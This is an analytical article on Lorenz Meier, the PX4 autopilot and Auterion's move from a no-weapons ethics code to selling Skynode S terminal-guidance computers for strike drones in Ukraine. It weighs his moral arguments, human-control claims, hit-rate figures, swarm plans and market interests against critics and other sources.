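# Lorenz Meier's interviews and public talks on military drone autonomy

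## From a no-weapons policy to arming Ukraine

Lorenz Meier is a computer scientist who runs Auterion, a company in Arlington, Virginia, that sells software and small onboard computers for drones. As a student at ETH Zurich, he began PX4, an open-source autopilot that drone makers around the world now use. He and Kevin Sartori founded Auterion in 2017 to sell products built on it. In its early years the company worked in mapping, inspection, delivery and reconnaissance, and its code of ethics ruled out weapons. Since 2024 it has openly sold computers that steer explosive drones to their targets in Ukraine, and Meier calls supplying them a moral obligation. He sells such drones and also speaks often, in interviews and at conferences, about what they can do and what armies should buy.

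### An autopilot anyone can copy

PX4 grew out of a student project. In *The Sky's the Limit for Open-source Drone Tech*, an essay for the chip designer Arm, Meier recalls wanting to run computer vision (software that interprets camera images) on a drone when no drone on sale could carry the necessary computer. Smartphones had just made motion sensors cheap, so he and 14 fellow students built the aircraft themselves. Their project, Pixhawk, started in 2008, and the PX4 software followed in 2011. A family of flight-control circuit boards later took the Pixhawk name. Meier also created MAVLink, the message format in which a drone and its ground station exchange commands and readings. His conference biography on Sched lists a 2017 doctorate in drone software architecture from ETH Zurich and the chairmanship of the Dronecode Foundation, which looks after these open projects.

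A four-rotor drone cannot stay level without an autopilot, which reads the motion sensors many times a second, works out how far the aircraft has tilted or drifted, and changes each motor's speed to correct it. Navigation builds on this control loop. Given a satellite position and a list of points to visit, the software flies the route without manual control. Saraga's *Drone software, Swiss made* compares PX4 to a smartphone's operating system because it runs the propellers, takes in sensor readings and accepts extra modules.

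The code is public under a permissive licence, so anyone may download it, alter it and sell the result for any purpose, without telling the developers. In June 2020 Auterion described a flight that carried Covid-19 samples to a laboratory; the same software could fly a drone carrying a grenade. A workshop can therefore use it to build an armed drone without a contract with Auterion or any contact with Meier. In *How open knowledge in cyberspace fuels drone weaponization* (2026), the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice (UNICRI) describes a surge in do-it-yourself armed drones and attributes it partly to online tutorials and open-source designs.

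### A ban on weapons, with the Pentagon as a customer

Auterion had military customers well before it had weapons. Its website lists a $2 million contract in April 2019 with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and that office's decision in August 2020 to standardize on PX4 and MAVLink for small drones. In DroneLife's *An In-Depth Conversation with Leaders of the Drone Open Source Community*, a 2019 piece in which weapons did not come up, Meier said that governments could inspect open code themselves and would not depend on one supplier.

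In September 2020 the Pentagon cleared five small, unarmed drones for its forces to buy, as Auterion's *One Company Could Transform U.S. Drone Industry* (2020) noted. That autumn Greater Zurich Area, an agency that promotes the region to investors, reported the company's American success and added in brackets that Auterion's code of ethics expressly excluded weaponized technologies and technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people. In the same report Meier called the Pentagon's choice "a move of geostrategic importance" and hoped that Central Europe would play its part in "the digital sovereignty of the West". Four years before Auterion moved into weapons, he was already making the geopolitical half of his later argument.

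The old policy excluded drones that carried bombs but allowed drones that carried cameras, no matter who was watching the footage. The war in Ukraine showed how limited this distinction was. *Swiss army uses drone technology. Should we worry?*, published in June 2022 by Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster, described small commercial drones following troops and guiding mortars to their exact positions. In most ways that matter to the people being targeted, an unarmed drone used this way is part of the weapon.

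### What Meier said in 2022 and 2023

Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. The public record from the next two years contains little about Meier's views on weapons, and his available statements concern other subjects. In a January 2022 *Forbes* interview, which the trade association CompTIA reposted, he named cargo scheduling, 3D mapping and building inspection as applications that other firms would write for his platform. On 3 June 2022, he accepted a prize at the Swiss Economic Forum. "We replace diesel delivery vehicles with cargo drones", he said in Auterion's (2022) statement, adding that robots would take over dangerous inspection work at height. The statement also said that the company worked only with customers and technologies that followed its code of ethics.

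The Dronecode Foundation's *Open Source* (2022) appeared eleven days later. Auterion sponsored the post for the PX4 Developer Summit, the yearly meeting of the software's developers and users. It retells the story of the 14 students, praises the permissive licence and does not mention the war. No title on Auterion's own list of posts from 2022 or 2023 mentions Ukraine or weapons. The titles for autumn 2022 are about parcel delivery and greener holiday shipping. Surveillance appears in March 2023, under the military abbreviation ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). In January 2024 the company advertised such missions "in GPS-denied conditions", which on a battlefield usually means jamming.

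In the 2022 prize announcement, Auterion listed the German manufacturer Quantum Systems among its customers. By June 2024, Ukrainian soldiers near Kharkiv were launching Quantum Systems reconnaissance drones that contained Auterion technology, according to *Switzerland’s drone dilemma*, Swissinfo's investigation of Auterion's change of course. Meier was probably closer to the war than his speeches suggested, though nothing he said at the time shows when or why he gave up the no-weapons policy.

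### The Swiss broadcasters' report

RTS, Switzerland's French-language public broadcaster, asked Meier about this directly. Its report, adapted by the German-language broadcaster SRF and published in English by Swissinfo as *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones*, said that the Israeli army used PX4 and that the software had been found in Ukrainian drones. Uzi Rubin, who helped develop Israel's Iron Dome air defence system, told RTS that anyone, including criminal organizations, could build a weapon with it. Modules that run the software cost from about €100. The report also cited an American warning to partners in the Middle East that the Islamic State might use PX4 in its drones.

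Meier declined to comment to either broadcaster, but the company answered by email on 26 April. The English article does not give the year, but it places Auterion's American office in California, which the headquarters left in May 2024. The email therefore dates from April 2024 at the latest, and probably from that month, though 2023 is also possible.

The email acknowledged that the technology was in use in conflicts. It said that thousands of people around the world now developed the software, and that any dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military applications, could be put to military use. This is correct as an account of open source, but it understates the company's part in the work. Auterion had credited itself with more than 56% of all code contributions to PX4 in 2020. If the email does date from 2024, it described a firm whose code other people had put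 into weapons while that firm was building a weapon component of its own. Auterion announced the component two months later, citing several months of development, hundreds of test flights and engagements at the front by Ukrainian customers.

ETH Zurich told RTS that it regretted the software's use in war and had no legal means of preventing it. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which enforces Swiss export controls, thought at first glance that the controls did not cover open-source tools. But it added that software usable for war was on the list of goods whose export the government banned after Russia's attack.

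### Skynode S and the new code

Auterion's change of policy became public over six weeks. In mid-May, Auterion (2024) announced that it had moved its headquarters to Arlington, next door to the Pentagon, citing billions of dollars in American defence spending on unmanned systems as one reason. (Swissinfo reported that the company moved from Zurich, but the company's announcement says it moved from Moorpark, California.) On 27 June it introduced Skynode S, a small computer and flight controller "for kinetic military use" ("kinetic" is the military's word for physical destruction). Skynode S keeps a drone on course to a target after jamming has cut the pilot's link. Auterion (2024) quoted Meier as proud to help Ukraine use drones "at an increasingly massive scale to repel the aggressor", and said the product was based on a commitment in the company's code of ethics.

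Auterion had rewritten that code at some point between autumn 2020 and June 2024. The best evidence for the old text is a one-sentence paraphrase by Greater Zurich Area, so only the clause on weapons can be compared closely with Auterion's current *Code of ethics*.

| Subject | Old code (2020 paraphrase) | Current code |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Excluded expressly | No mention |
| Injury to people | Excludes technology with this as its principal purpose | Excludes technology whose purpose breaches widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |
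| Governments as customers | Not covered in the paraphrase | Only those with democratic elections and a free press |
| Duty to supply | Not covered in the paraphrase | Technology will not be withheld from democratic institutions that protect "the freedoms we enjoy" |

A strike drone fails the old test on two counts, and this is clear from the drone alone. Under the new code, the decision depends on the buyer. International law permits armed forces to kill enemy soldiers in war, so the legal clause allows most weapons and excludes only those with an unlawful purpose. Auterion has also promised not to turn down democratic armies. This goes further than dropping its ban, which would have left it free to refuse them.

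The new wording still has two gaps. The limit on customers applies to governments, but Auterion mostly sells to drone manufacturers, and the code has no rule on whom those manufacturers may supply. The code also commits Auterion to contributing its improvements to open-source projects. Any government can use what Auterion contributes to PX4, including those the next clause excludes, and the code doesn't specify which improvements the company keeps back.

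### The moral argument and its critics

Meier made his case most fully in September 2024, when he spoke to Magill (2024) for *Auterion's Skynode S Counters Russian Jamming*. He said technology companies have "a moral imperative, a moral obligation" to stand behind liberal democracies and the armed forces that guard their freedoms, and should not withhold their technology from them. He told Swissinfo much the same, adding that the aim was to ensure those democracies "can defend themselves".

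Meier has not set out his argument step by step, but it is easy to reconstruct. Technology companies depend on freedoms that armed forces protect. Some of those forces face an aggressor, and commercial technology can improve their chances. A company that withholds such technology is therefore making a choice that also harms people. The argument is stronger because PX4 is open source and was already being used in the war. A refusal by Auterion would not have ended that use, only denied Ukraine the better version.

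The comparison Meier offered Magill is weaker. He said Auterion's commercial technology, "just like Windows or Android", can also serve in a military context. That fairly describes PX4, but according to the same article, Auterion adds an app for battlefield use called Track and Intercept, which follows a target and steers the drone into it. Meier needs the argument from duty to defend this work because Auterion writes the targeting app, unlike Microsoft, which isn't responsible for every army that runs Windows.

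He has since gone further. In February 2026 Auterion signed a production deal with the Ukrainian drone maker Airlogix. *Ukraine's drone war ignites European production drive* (McElroy, 2026) pictures him at the signing with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius. In 2022 his examples had been diesel vans and high-altitude inspection, but in July 2026 he told Biggs (2026), in *Auterion's CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy*, that warfare and defence were "the most important problem we could possibly be working on right now".

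Romeo Durscher attributes the change to money. He served on Auterion's American management team from 2021 to 2023, and McNabb (2022), in *An Open Source Drone Platform is More Relevant than Ever*, introduces him as the company's vice-president for public safety, the business of selling drones to fire brigades and rescue services. He told Swissinfo that this business was slow to take off and that investors wanted a market with "millions and millions of dollars" in it, so it was "almost a no-brainer" that Auterion would end up at the front in Eastern Europe. He called the talk of protecting democracy "a feel-good statement". Durscher left before Skynode S appeared, and his line of business lost out, which may colour his view. Still, the company's own announcements partly support his account. In one it cites Pentagon spending, and in the other it attributes the change to "customers' needs and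 requests". None of this refutes Meier, since a profitable act can also be a duty. But it does mean that his conviction has never been tested against his commercial interest, so outsiders cannot tell how much it influenced the decision.

Andrew Reddie, who runs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, raised a different worry. "As soon as your technology exists, there are risks of spillover", he told Swissinfo, and export controls are hard to enforce on software. The warning comes years too late for PX4. It applies more to Skynode S, because thousands of units fly into enemy territory and some will presumably fail to explode. Auterion's code governs whom the company deals with, but it can't prevent the other side from recovering those units.

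Swiss public money helped fund the robotics research from which Auterion came. Swiss neutrality rests on a Hague Convention that requires equal treatment of the parties to a war, and Switzerland interprets this strictly, banning weapons exports to states at war. In August 2024 a committee of the Swiss Senate rejected even a proposal to send Ukraine flak jackets and helmets for civilians. Auterion kept its research office in Zurich and told Swissinfo that the staff there work exclusively on civilian business. Swiss export rules cover whatever they develop, regardless of where the company has its headquarters. But Meier told Magill that the battlefield product is the commercial Skynode S with an app on top, so an engineer in Zurich who improves the shared base may also improve the weapon. No Swiss authority has addressed this issue. SECO would not discuss individual companies and said any further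 obligations of an ETH spin-off were a matter for ETH, which replied that it has no influence over a private firm's decisions.

Swissinfo also asked which countries count as liberal democracies, and Meier refused to name any besides Ukraine and the United States. Other sources supply part of the answer. According to UNDEF's *Skynode S*, an Argentine defence university's repost of a report from Washington, the firm was also working for Britain and the Netherlands, and deals in Taiwan and Germany followed. Other countries are harder to classify, because elections and press freedom come in degrees and some elected governments wage wars that other democracies condemn. The Israeli army, according to RTS, already uses PX4, which requires no one's permission. A duty to supply democracies should settle whether it could also buy Skynode S, but under the published wording only Auterion can say.

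### Projects that kept the ban

The developers behind ArduPilot, the other large open-source autopilot that runs on Pixhawk boards, made the opposite choice. Their 2018 code of conduct has developers pledge not to knowingly support the weaponization of systems that use the software. It forbids them to modify the code for that purpose or to design, test or use armed systems that run it, even in a private capacity. Maintainers can reject contributions and ban offenders.

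The no-weapons pledge binds only the people who write ArduPilot, not those who download it. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with small drones smuggled close to their targets. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) confirms that the drones navigated with ArduPilot. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that the project's original creators were in awe. The pledge, by then seven years old, had not kept the software from being used in war. It can keep its signatories from helping, but Meier argues that declining to help is wrong in a war like Ukraine's.

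A hardware seller has more control over how its products are used than an open-source developer, because it can refuse customers. ANYbotics, another ETH spin-off, contractually forbids armed use of its four-legged robots. Holybro makes flight controllers to the Pixhawk standard, which Meier started. Under its *Code of Conduct*, it refuses sales for weapons, missile or bomb guidance, and any military drones. Skynode S would violate more than one of these restrictions.

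## What the drone does alone and what a person decides

The main military use of Skynode S is guiding weapons, a use that Holybro's rules exclude. Meier says a person picks the target and the onboard computer flies the last stretch. How much control the person has depends largely on how long before the strike they pick the target.

### From the tap to the strike

An FPV pilot needs one radio link to receive video from the drone and another to send it commands. Both tend to fail close to the target. Russian forces have put jammers on "every trench, every tank, every vehicle", Meier told Magill, so a pilot attacking a tank loses the picture while closing in. Trees, buildings and uneven ground also block radio waves when the drone flies low. *Killer Robots Are About to Fill Ukrainian Skies* (Marson and Michaels, 2024), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes Ukrainian crews that keep a second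 drone in the air to relay the signal, and Russians who hide tanks behind hills to block the signal again.

With terminal guidance, the drone no longer needs the link at that point. The pilot flies towards the target as usual, and someone marks it on the video with a tap and switches modes. The software then finds the marked patch of the image in each new frame and steers towards it, even if the target moves. Developers call this pixel-lock. Marson and Michaels report that in a dugout in the spring of 2024, a navigator marked a Russian ammunition truck on a tablet with a stylus, the pilot flicked a switch, and an Auterion computer flew the drone into the truck from a few hundred yards away. "None of this is new", Meier told them, because expensive missiles have worked this way since the 1970s. "The difference is the price." He said Skynode S costs about as much as an Android phone.

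The method still depends on radio until the crew taps the target. Vyriy, a Ukrainian competitor, told the same reporters that Russian jamming had recently begun to cut the analogue video its pilots use to reach the strike zone. Skynode S sends digital video, which is harder to jam, but a crew that loses the picture before marking a target cannot lock on to it.

Locking on to a target early helps a drone avoid jamming but makes the target harder to track. A crew can switch to autopilot roughly two-thirds of a mile out, beyond the short range of most jammers. But a vehicle may fill very little of the picture at that distance, and a drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that reliability drops quickly when a target is only a few pixels (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). Better cameras help, but they raise the price of a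 drone that flies only once.

A drone that can keep attacking when its radio link is jammed cannot receive an order to stop while the link is down. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian operators who can override autonomous functions, but an override needs a working link. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 40 seconds to reach a target it locked onto from just over a kilometre away, and in that time a targeted truck can stop beside a bus or a targeted soldier can surrender.

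### "Anything more autonomous"

When Skynode S appeared in 2024, Meier compared it to the Javelin, an American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile. The Javelin is a "fire and forget" weapon, which means the gunner locks it onto a target before launch and it then steers itself. "I would have serious concerns about anything more autonomous", Meier said, according to The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use*, which cited *Forbes*. He added that much more was possible "without allowing drones to autonomously pick targets".

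His limit therefore concerns who picks the target, and American policy uses nearly the same test. The Pentagon's directive, as CSIS summarizes it, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that pursues the truck a navigator has tapped falls outside this definition. Auterion was less careful in its marketing, writing in a June 2024 release that Skynode S allowed "fully autonomous flight to reach and destroy ground targets". That phrase allows for a person choosing the target, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the drone chooses.

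In February 2026 Meier told McElroy that it was "still a human operator" who chose the target and then attacked it. The same article also describes each drone in a swarm as making "its own choices", but those are the reporter's words. Resilience Media quotes a similar promise from Auterion and its Ukrainian partner Airlogix about their jointly built strike drones: "a human operator designates every target; the software automates execution after that decision."

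Judging by the wording, Meier's limit has not changed, but the kind of statement has. In 2024 he said what he would object to, while in 2026 he described current practice, and "still" could describe either an arrangement he means to keep or one he expects to end. He may well hold the same view, but Auterion's code of ethics does not mention weapons, so the limit depends on his word and on how the company builds its software.

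That software now does more of the work that comes before the choice. When Auterion launched its swarm software Nemyx in September 2025, Meier said that it "rapidly identifies, prioritizes, and neutralizes multiple threats". Janes reported that a person still authorized the lethal effects in a live test four months later. Someone who approves the top entry on a computer's list still makes the decision, but contributes less to it than the navigator who found the truck on the video.

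### The Javelin comparison at long range

The comparison is fair for a small FPV drone, though it understates the human role in one respect. A Javelin gunner commits before launch, whereas an FPV crew watches the target until the last kilometre or so.

It fits long-range drones much less well. The Decoder reports that the same technology could pick out a specific machine part in an oil refinery and steer into it, and that it had been tested on larger Ukrainian drones similar to the Russian Lancet and the Iranian Shahed. Meier said the tests had "proved that it can accurately hit targets" and that the system would reach the front within weeks. Auterion has since completed a long-range strike drone for the Pentagon's Artemis programme. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* gives its range as up to 1,000 miles. Defense and Munitions' *Auterion successfully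 completes DIU project to deliver long range deep strike drone* lists navigation without GPS and the final attack among its trials.

A Javelin missile flies for well under a minute, while a drone cruising at 200 kilometres an hour takes about eight hours to cover 1,000 miles. If the drone has no video link near the target, a person has to choose before launch which part of the refinery it should hit, probably from a photograph, and the drone has to find that part by itself.

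A tracker follows a patch that someone has just marked, but a drone that arrives alone must find its target by judging whether the pipework in front of it matches what it has stored. Euromaidan Press reports that such judgements can fail in snow if the software has not trained on it. After Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them so that the planes would no longer match stored images. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see.

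Cruise missiles are a better comparison. Some have matched the ground below them to stored pictures for decades, and few people would say they pick their own targets. By that standard, a drone that attacks one chosen part of one refinery stays within Meier's limit. But the person's decision is older by the time it takes effect, and a repair crew may have arrived in those eight hours. The companies' assurance that software acts only "after that decision" applies whether the gap is 40 seconds or eight hours.

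The limit would be harder to apply to a moving target. An operator can't mark a particular missile launcher hours in advance if it may drive away before the drone arrives. The operator could instead tell the drone to attack any launcher in a certain area, but then the person chooses the category and the software chooses the individual vehicle. Whether "designates every target" would permit this depends on what counts as a target. The question is becoming a practical one. In September 2026 the aviation site aero.de reported, in *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026), that series production of more than 5,000 long-range Auterion and Airlogix drones for Ukraine had begun near Munich.

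### How often the drones hit

Meier's practical argument for terminal guidance is that it wastes fewer drones. The average number of drones used per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate, provided that each drone has the same chance of hitting and one miss does not affect the next attempt.

| Who gives the figure | Without terminal guidance | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Meier, in The Decoder | 20–40% for manual drones that lose their link (2.5–5 drones per hit) | 100% in first deployments (1) |
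| Auterion, June 2024 | 20% (5) | Over 90% (about 1.1) |
| Pilots, in Marson and Michaels | About 20%, depending on skill (5) | None given |
| Vyriy, in Marson and Michaels | None given | About 90% once autopilot is on (1.1) |
| CSIS | 10–20% (5–10) | 70–80% (1.3–1.4) |

Meier, Auterion, the pilots and Vyriy did not say how many flights their numbers were based on. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a stake in the reported rates, and its summary gives the rates without a sample size.

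The missing number of attacks matters most for the 100% hit rate. If the first deployments consisted of ten attacks, a drone with a true hit rate of 74% would still hit every time in about one case out of twenty. Early users also tend to be good crews with well-chosen targets, facing an enemy who has not yet adapted. Meier seems to have understood this, since he said he did not expect the rate to stay so high.

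The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting point. Auterion's release used 20%, the bottom of the 20 to 40% range given by Meier, its chief executive. Going from 20% to 90% is a 4.5-fold increase, while going from 40% to 90% is a 2.25-fold increase. Meier's range refers to manual drones that have lost their link, whereas the pilots' estimate of one in five covers FPV drones in general. Drones that lose their link should do worse than average, yet the bottom of Meier's range matches the pilots' overall figure, so one of the two estimates is probably imprecise.

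The CSIS figures have a similar problem. The paper describes a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% as three to four times, but that holds only from a starting point of 20%; from 10%, the gain is seven or eight times. It also says that crews now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which implies an earlier success rate of only 11 to 13%. CSIS also uses a generous definition of success. It notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point on the target. That may be enough against a group of soldiers, but hitting a refinery part requires something closer to what Meier described.

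Vyriy's figure has a different weakness, which may also affect Auterion's. Its founder, Oleksiy Babenko, claimed about nine hits in ten "once autopilot is engaged", which leaves out drones that jamming stops on the way to the target. A mission's chance of success is the share of drones that reach lock-on multiplied by the share of those that hit. If, for illustration, 60 of every 100 drones launched lock on and 90% of those hit, 100 launches produce 54 hits, or nearly two drones per hit instead of 1.1. The improvement over a manual rate of 20% for whole missions then falls from 4.5 times to 2.7 times.

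Auterion did not say whether its "over 90%" counted launches or locks. If it counted launches, more than nine in ten drones must have arrived with a usable picture and a target to mark, which would be remarkable given the heavy jamming at the front. Auterion (2024) also published a version of the release, on a page dated 28 June, that omits the percentages and claims immunity to jamming only "during terminal approach phase". It isn't clear which version came last. The narrower claim is easier to believe because it covers only the part of the flight that uses terminal guidance.

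Despite these problems, it is fairly safe to say that terminal guidance saves drones. A competitor and a think tank both report large gains, and the way the technology works gives good reason to expect them. Orders have also grown. CSIS counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among Ukraine's purchases begun in 2024, a year in which the country built nearly 2 million drones. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that deliveries of 50,000 such drones began in July 2026. But the German government is paying for them, so the order is weaker evidence of performance than it would be if Ukrainian units had spent their own money. The claimed improvement "from 20% to over 90%" should be treated as advertising until someone publishes the flight data.

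### Drones that chose for themselves

Reports in 2026 described drones on both sides that had crossed the line Meier drew. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) says that a Russian drone chose its own target at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July and killed three civilians. Niemeyer (2026), in *Die Drohne entscheidet selbst, wen sie tötet*, also reports that the drone decided for itself how to proceed. According to DroneXL, the drone carried an unencrypted Nvidia computer, which should make its software easier to examine. But even if the software can choose targets, that does not prove it chose this one.

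The Ukrainian case is older and rests on one man's account. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer whom the published accounts don't connect with Auterion, told *New Scientist* about a 2024 test of ten quadcopters in what he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of that year. The drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers without a person approving any strike. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) says they were set to destroy anything in a given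 area.

The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy has systems to promote. He is now building a battery of 64 interceptors. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that the battery needs a person only at the last step. Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. But one developer it interviewed said that both sides already had the capability and were not using it widely. If that is right, a trial with ten drones could have taken place.

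If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the test took place at about the time Meier was voicing his "serious concerns". It is a clear example of what he said he did not want, because the operators chose a place and left the drones to choose which people to target. His limit applies to the targeting app that Auterion writes. Skynode S also runs apps that its users install, and Meier's remarks about the Javelin do not establish what those apps are allowed to do.

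## Large numbers, swarms and interceptors

Kokhanovskyy's test used ten drones, but Meier wants armies to own hundreds of thousands, and he has developed his case in interviews since 2024. He says guidance is an old technology that has recently become cheap, so armies can afford guided weapons in bulk. Western armies can't train enough pilots to fly them one at a time, so he thinks one person has to direct many. Because the drones will come from different makers, he says, they need common software. Auterion sells that software, so his argument also promotes its product.

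### What cheap guidance buys

In 2024 The Decoder reported that Skynode S cost a mid-three-digit dollar sum, with a discount for Ukraine. A year later the Pentagon was paying $50 million for 33,000 kits, according to Euromaidan Press, citing the *Financial Times*. That is about $1,500 each for the computer with a camera and a radio. Vyriy, a Ukrainian competitor, runs its software on a $15 computer with a camera that costs about the same. Marson and Michaels report that it is trying to stay under $50.

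These differences affect whether guidance saves money. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and hits one time in five under manual control, so each hit uses up $2,500 worth of drones. The hit rate then has to exceed 22% for a $50 module to pay for itself, 40% for a $500 module and 80% for a $1,500 kit. At the Pentagon's price, Skynode S has to perform nearly as well as Auterion advertises before it beats buying more unguided drones. This calculation leaves out some points in Meier's favour. Guided drones can reach some targets that manual pilots can't, and each failed flight means more time under fire for the crew.

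In February 2026 Meier told McElroy that the new drones were "roughly 50-100 times cheaper", without naming the weapon he was comparing them with. A Javelin missile costs roughly $200,000, so the claim works if he meant an FPV drone with a Skynode S. But he was speaking after signing a deal for long-range drones. The German government's order for more than 5,000 of those is worth about €300 million, or just under €60,000 each, according to industry sources in *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los*. An American Tomahawk cruise missile costs roughly $2 million, which makes these drones closer to thirty times cheaper.

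Meier told McElroy that drones cannot easily seize or hold territory but can stop an assault. He argues for large numbers of them mainly as a deterrent.

### The pilot shortage

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their movements under one operator. Meier told Biggs (2026), in *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test*, that Western armies need swarms because the United States, Britain and Germany cannot quickly build the "massive pool of trained FPV pilots" that Ukraine has. "You can't have 10,000 FPV pilots," he said.

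He didn't say how long training takes or how many pilots those armies already have, and it isn't obvious why they would need 10,000. A pilot who flies five missions a day uses about 1,800 drones a year, so fewer than 20 pilots could use all of the Pentagon's 33,000 kits in a year. The real need is much larger because pilots sleep, get killed and have to cover a long front, but an army needs 10,000 pilots at once only if it wants 10,000 drones in the air at once. The shortage is therefore a good argument for swarms in massed attacks, where many drones arrive together and overwhelm the defence, but a weaker one for replacing pilots who attack one vehicle after another.

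Terminal guidance may also ease the shortage without a swarm. Marson and Michaels report that one pilot told Auterion its computer made hitting Russian targets so easy that it was boring. If that is typical, armies could train ordinary soldiers to fly one drone each. But Euromaidan Press, summarizing a *Forbes* report, says that frontline commanders had mixed results with AI-guided drones and that human pilots remained better.

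### Android, English and the office computer

In February 2025, Meier and Klaus Kappen, chief technology officer of the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, announced a partnership on stage in Munich. To explain the need for common software, Meier asked the audience to imagine NATO having to fight "without English, without a common language", according to Resilience Media's *Rheinmetall and Auterion Announce New NATO-Wide Military Hardware-Software Partnership* (2025). He described the goal as "a coordinated strike in the hundreds", in which some drones jam air defences while others carry warheads.

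In an interview that September, he compared Auterion to Android, Google's operating system for phones from many makers. TBPN Digest's summary, *Auterion raises $130M to build the Android-equivalent OS for military drone swarms* (2025), reports that he likened drone communications to the mobile phone industry of the 1980s, when each system was proprietary. In July 2026 he told Biggs that armies were at the stage offices had been at in the 1980s. Companies could manage a few computers by hand, but as they bought more they needed operating systems, networks and ways to administer them all.

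The underlying problem is real, and people with no product to sell describe it in the same terms. In the British Army's *Strength in swarms*, the leader of a project that let British, American and Australian swarms exchange data says that "machines need common languages to work together effectively".

But a common language is different from a common operating system. Nobody owns English, so two armies can speak it without buying from the same company, while Google controls much of what makes Android useful. Meier has built both a language, MAVLink, which he gave away, and an operating system, AuterionOS, which is a product and which Nemyx runs on. The British project supports the case for a shared language, and a government can also organize one.

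His fullest attack on single-supplier systems came in an essay on 1 July 2026, which DroneXL (2026) examined in detail. Crewed aircraft are expensive, Meier argues, because so much of the machine exists to keep people alive. A drone protects nobody, so it can be cheap and short-lived. Governments can then replace their drones every two or three years through repeated competitions, and the lasting value moves into the software. He objects to newer contractors that own this software layer and also build drones, because no sensible manufacturer will put its best work into a rival's platform. DroneXL takes this as a shot at Anduril, the American weapons company behind the Lattice software. In the TBPN interview Meier had named Anduril, crediting it as a trailblazer but describing its system as closed. (A closed system has its own advantage, since one company tests the drone and the software together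 and has to answer for both.)

DroneXL found that the purchases Meier cites largely support his account. In February the Pentagon held a contest and ordered 30,000 attack drones from eleven companies for roughly $150 million, with another round to follow. Germany signed parallel contracts with three suppliers, and Ukraine opened its first competitive tender for strike drones in June.

The essay did not mention that Auterion had commercial interests in all three countries. It had won a production award in the Pentagon's contest. Rheinmetall, one of Germany's three suppliers, had bought a sizable share of Auterion in November 2025. Auterion also co-owns the Airlogix venture that supplies Ukraine. Meier told Biggs that month that Auterion works with drone manufacturers and is not one itself. That distinction has since become less clear. On 20 November 2026, Auterion agreed to found a second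 joint venture, with the Ukrainian company SkyFall, to make Shrike FPV drones in Germany, as hartpunkt's *Auterion und SkyFall wollen Shrike-Strike-Drohnen nun auch in Deutschland fertigen* (2026) reported. By Meier's own reasoning, other drone makers now have some reason to hesitate before building on Auterion's platform.

DroneXL accepts Meier's account of the market but rejects his remedy. It argues that Windows standardized computing and Microsoft then used that position to extract fees for two decades, so an army that avoids depending on one drone maker could end up depending on one operating system. DroneXL would prefer that governments own the interface and let all vendors, including Auterion, compete to implement it.

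Auterion's latest product illustrates the worry. The Nemyx VLS, a launcher it presented in October 2026, holds drones from several makers and keeps them charged and updated. CPM Defence Network's *Auterion Nemyx* (2026) says customers can change drone suppliers without replacing the launcher. The compatible drones listed in the article all come from Auterion's partners, so a buyer can replace the drone much more easily than the software. Meier could fairly reply that an interface specification can't fly a drone without software to implement it, and that governments write standards slowly. Those are reasons to buy Auterion's software now, but a government could do so and still insist on owning the interface.

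### Ordered, shipped and used in combat

The volume figures Meier cites have grown quickly, and they measure different things. A "unit" or "system" is often an Auterion computer that another company builds into its drone. Some figures are for orders and others are for shipments, but none are for units used in combat.

In an early announcement of Skynode S, Auterion quoted Meier as saying that it would be produced "in the tens of thousands". Marson and Michaels wrote in November 2024 that Ukraine would receive tens of thousands, which should reach the battlefield early in 2025. They came later than that, and in July 2025 Meier told the *Financial Times* that Auterion had shipped thousands and was "now shipping tens of thousands". Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones* quotes him as calling the Pentagon contract ten times larger than the previous one,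 which puts the earlier contract at about 3,300 modules.

| Date | Figure | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 33,000 kits | Ordered by the Pentagon for Ukraine, due by the end of 2025 | Meier, in Militarnyi |
| January 2026 | Over 30,000 units | Shipped in 2025, to all customers | Meier, in Biggs |
| July 2026 | 50,000 Shrike drones | Ordered; deliveries had begun | Auterion, in Rozouvan |
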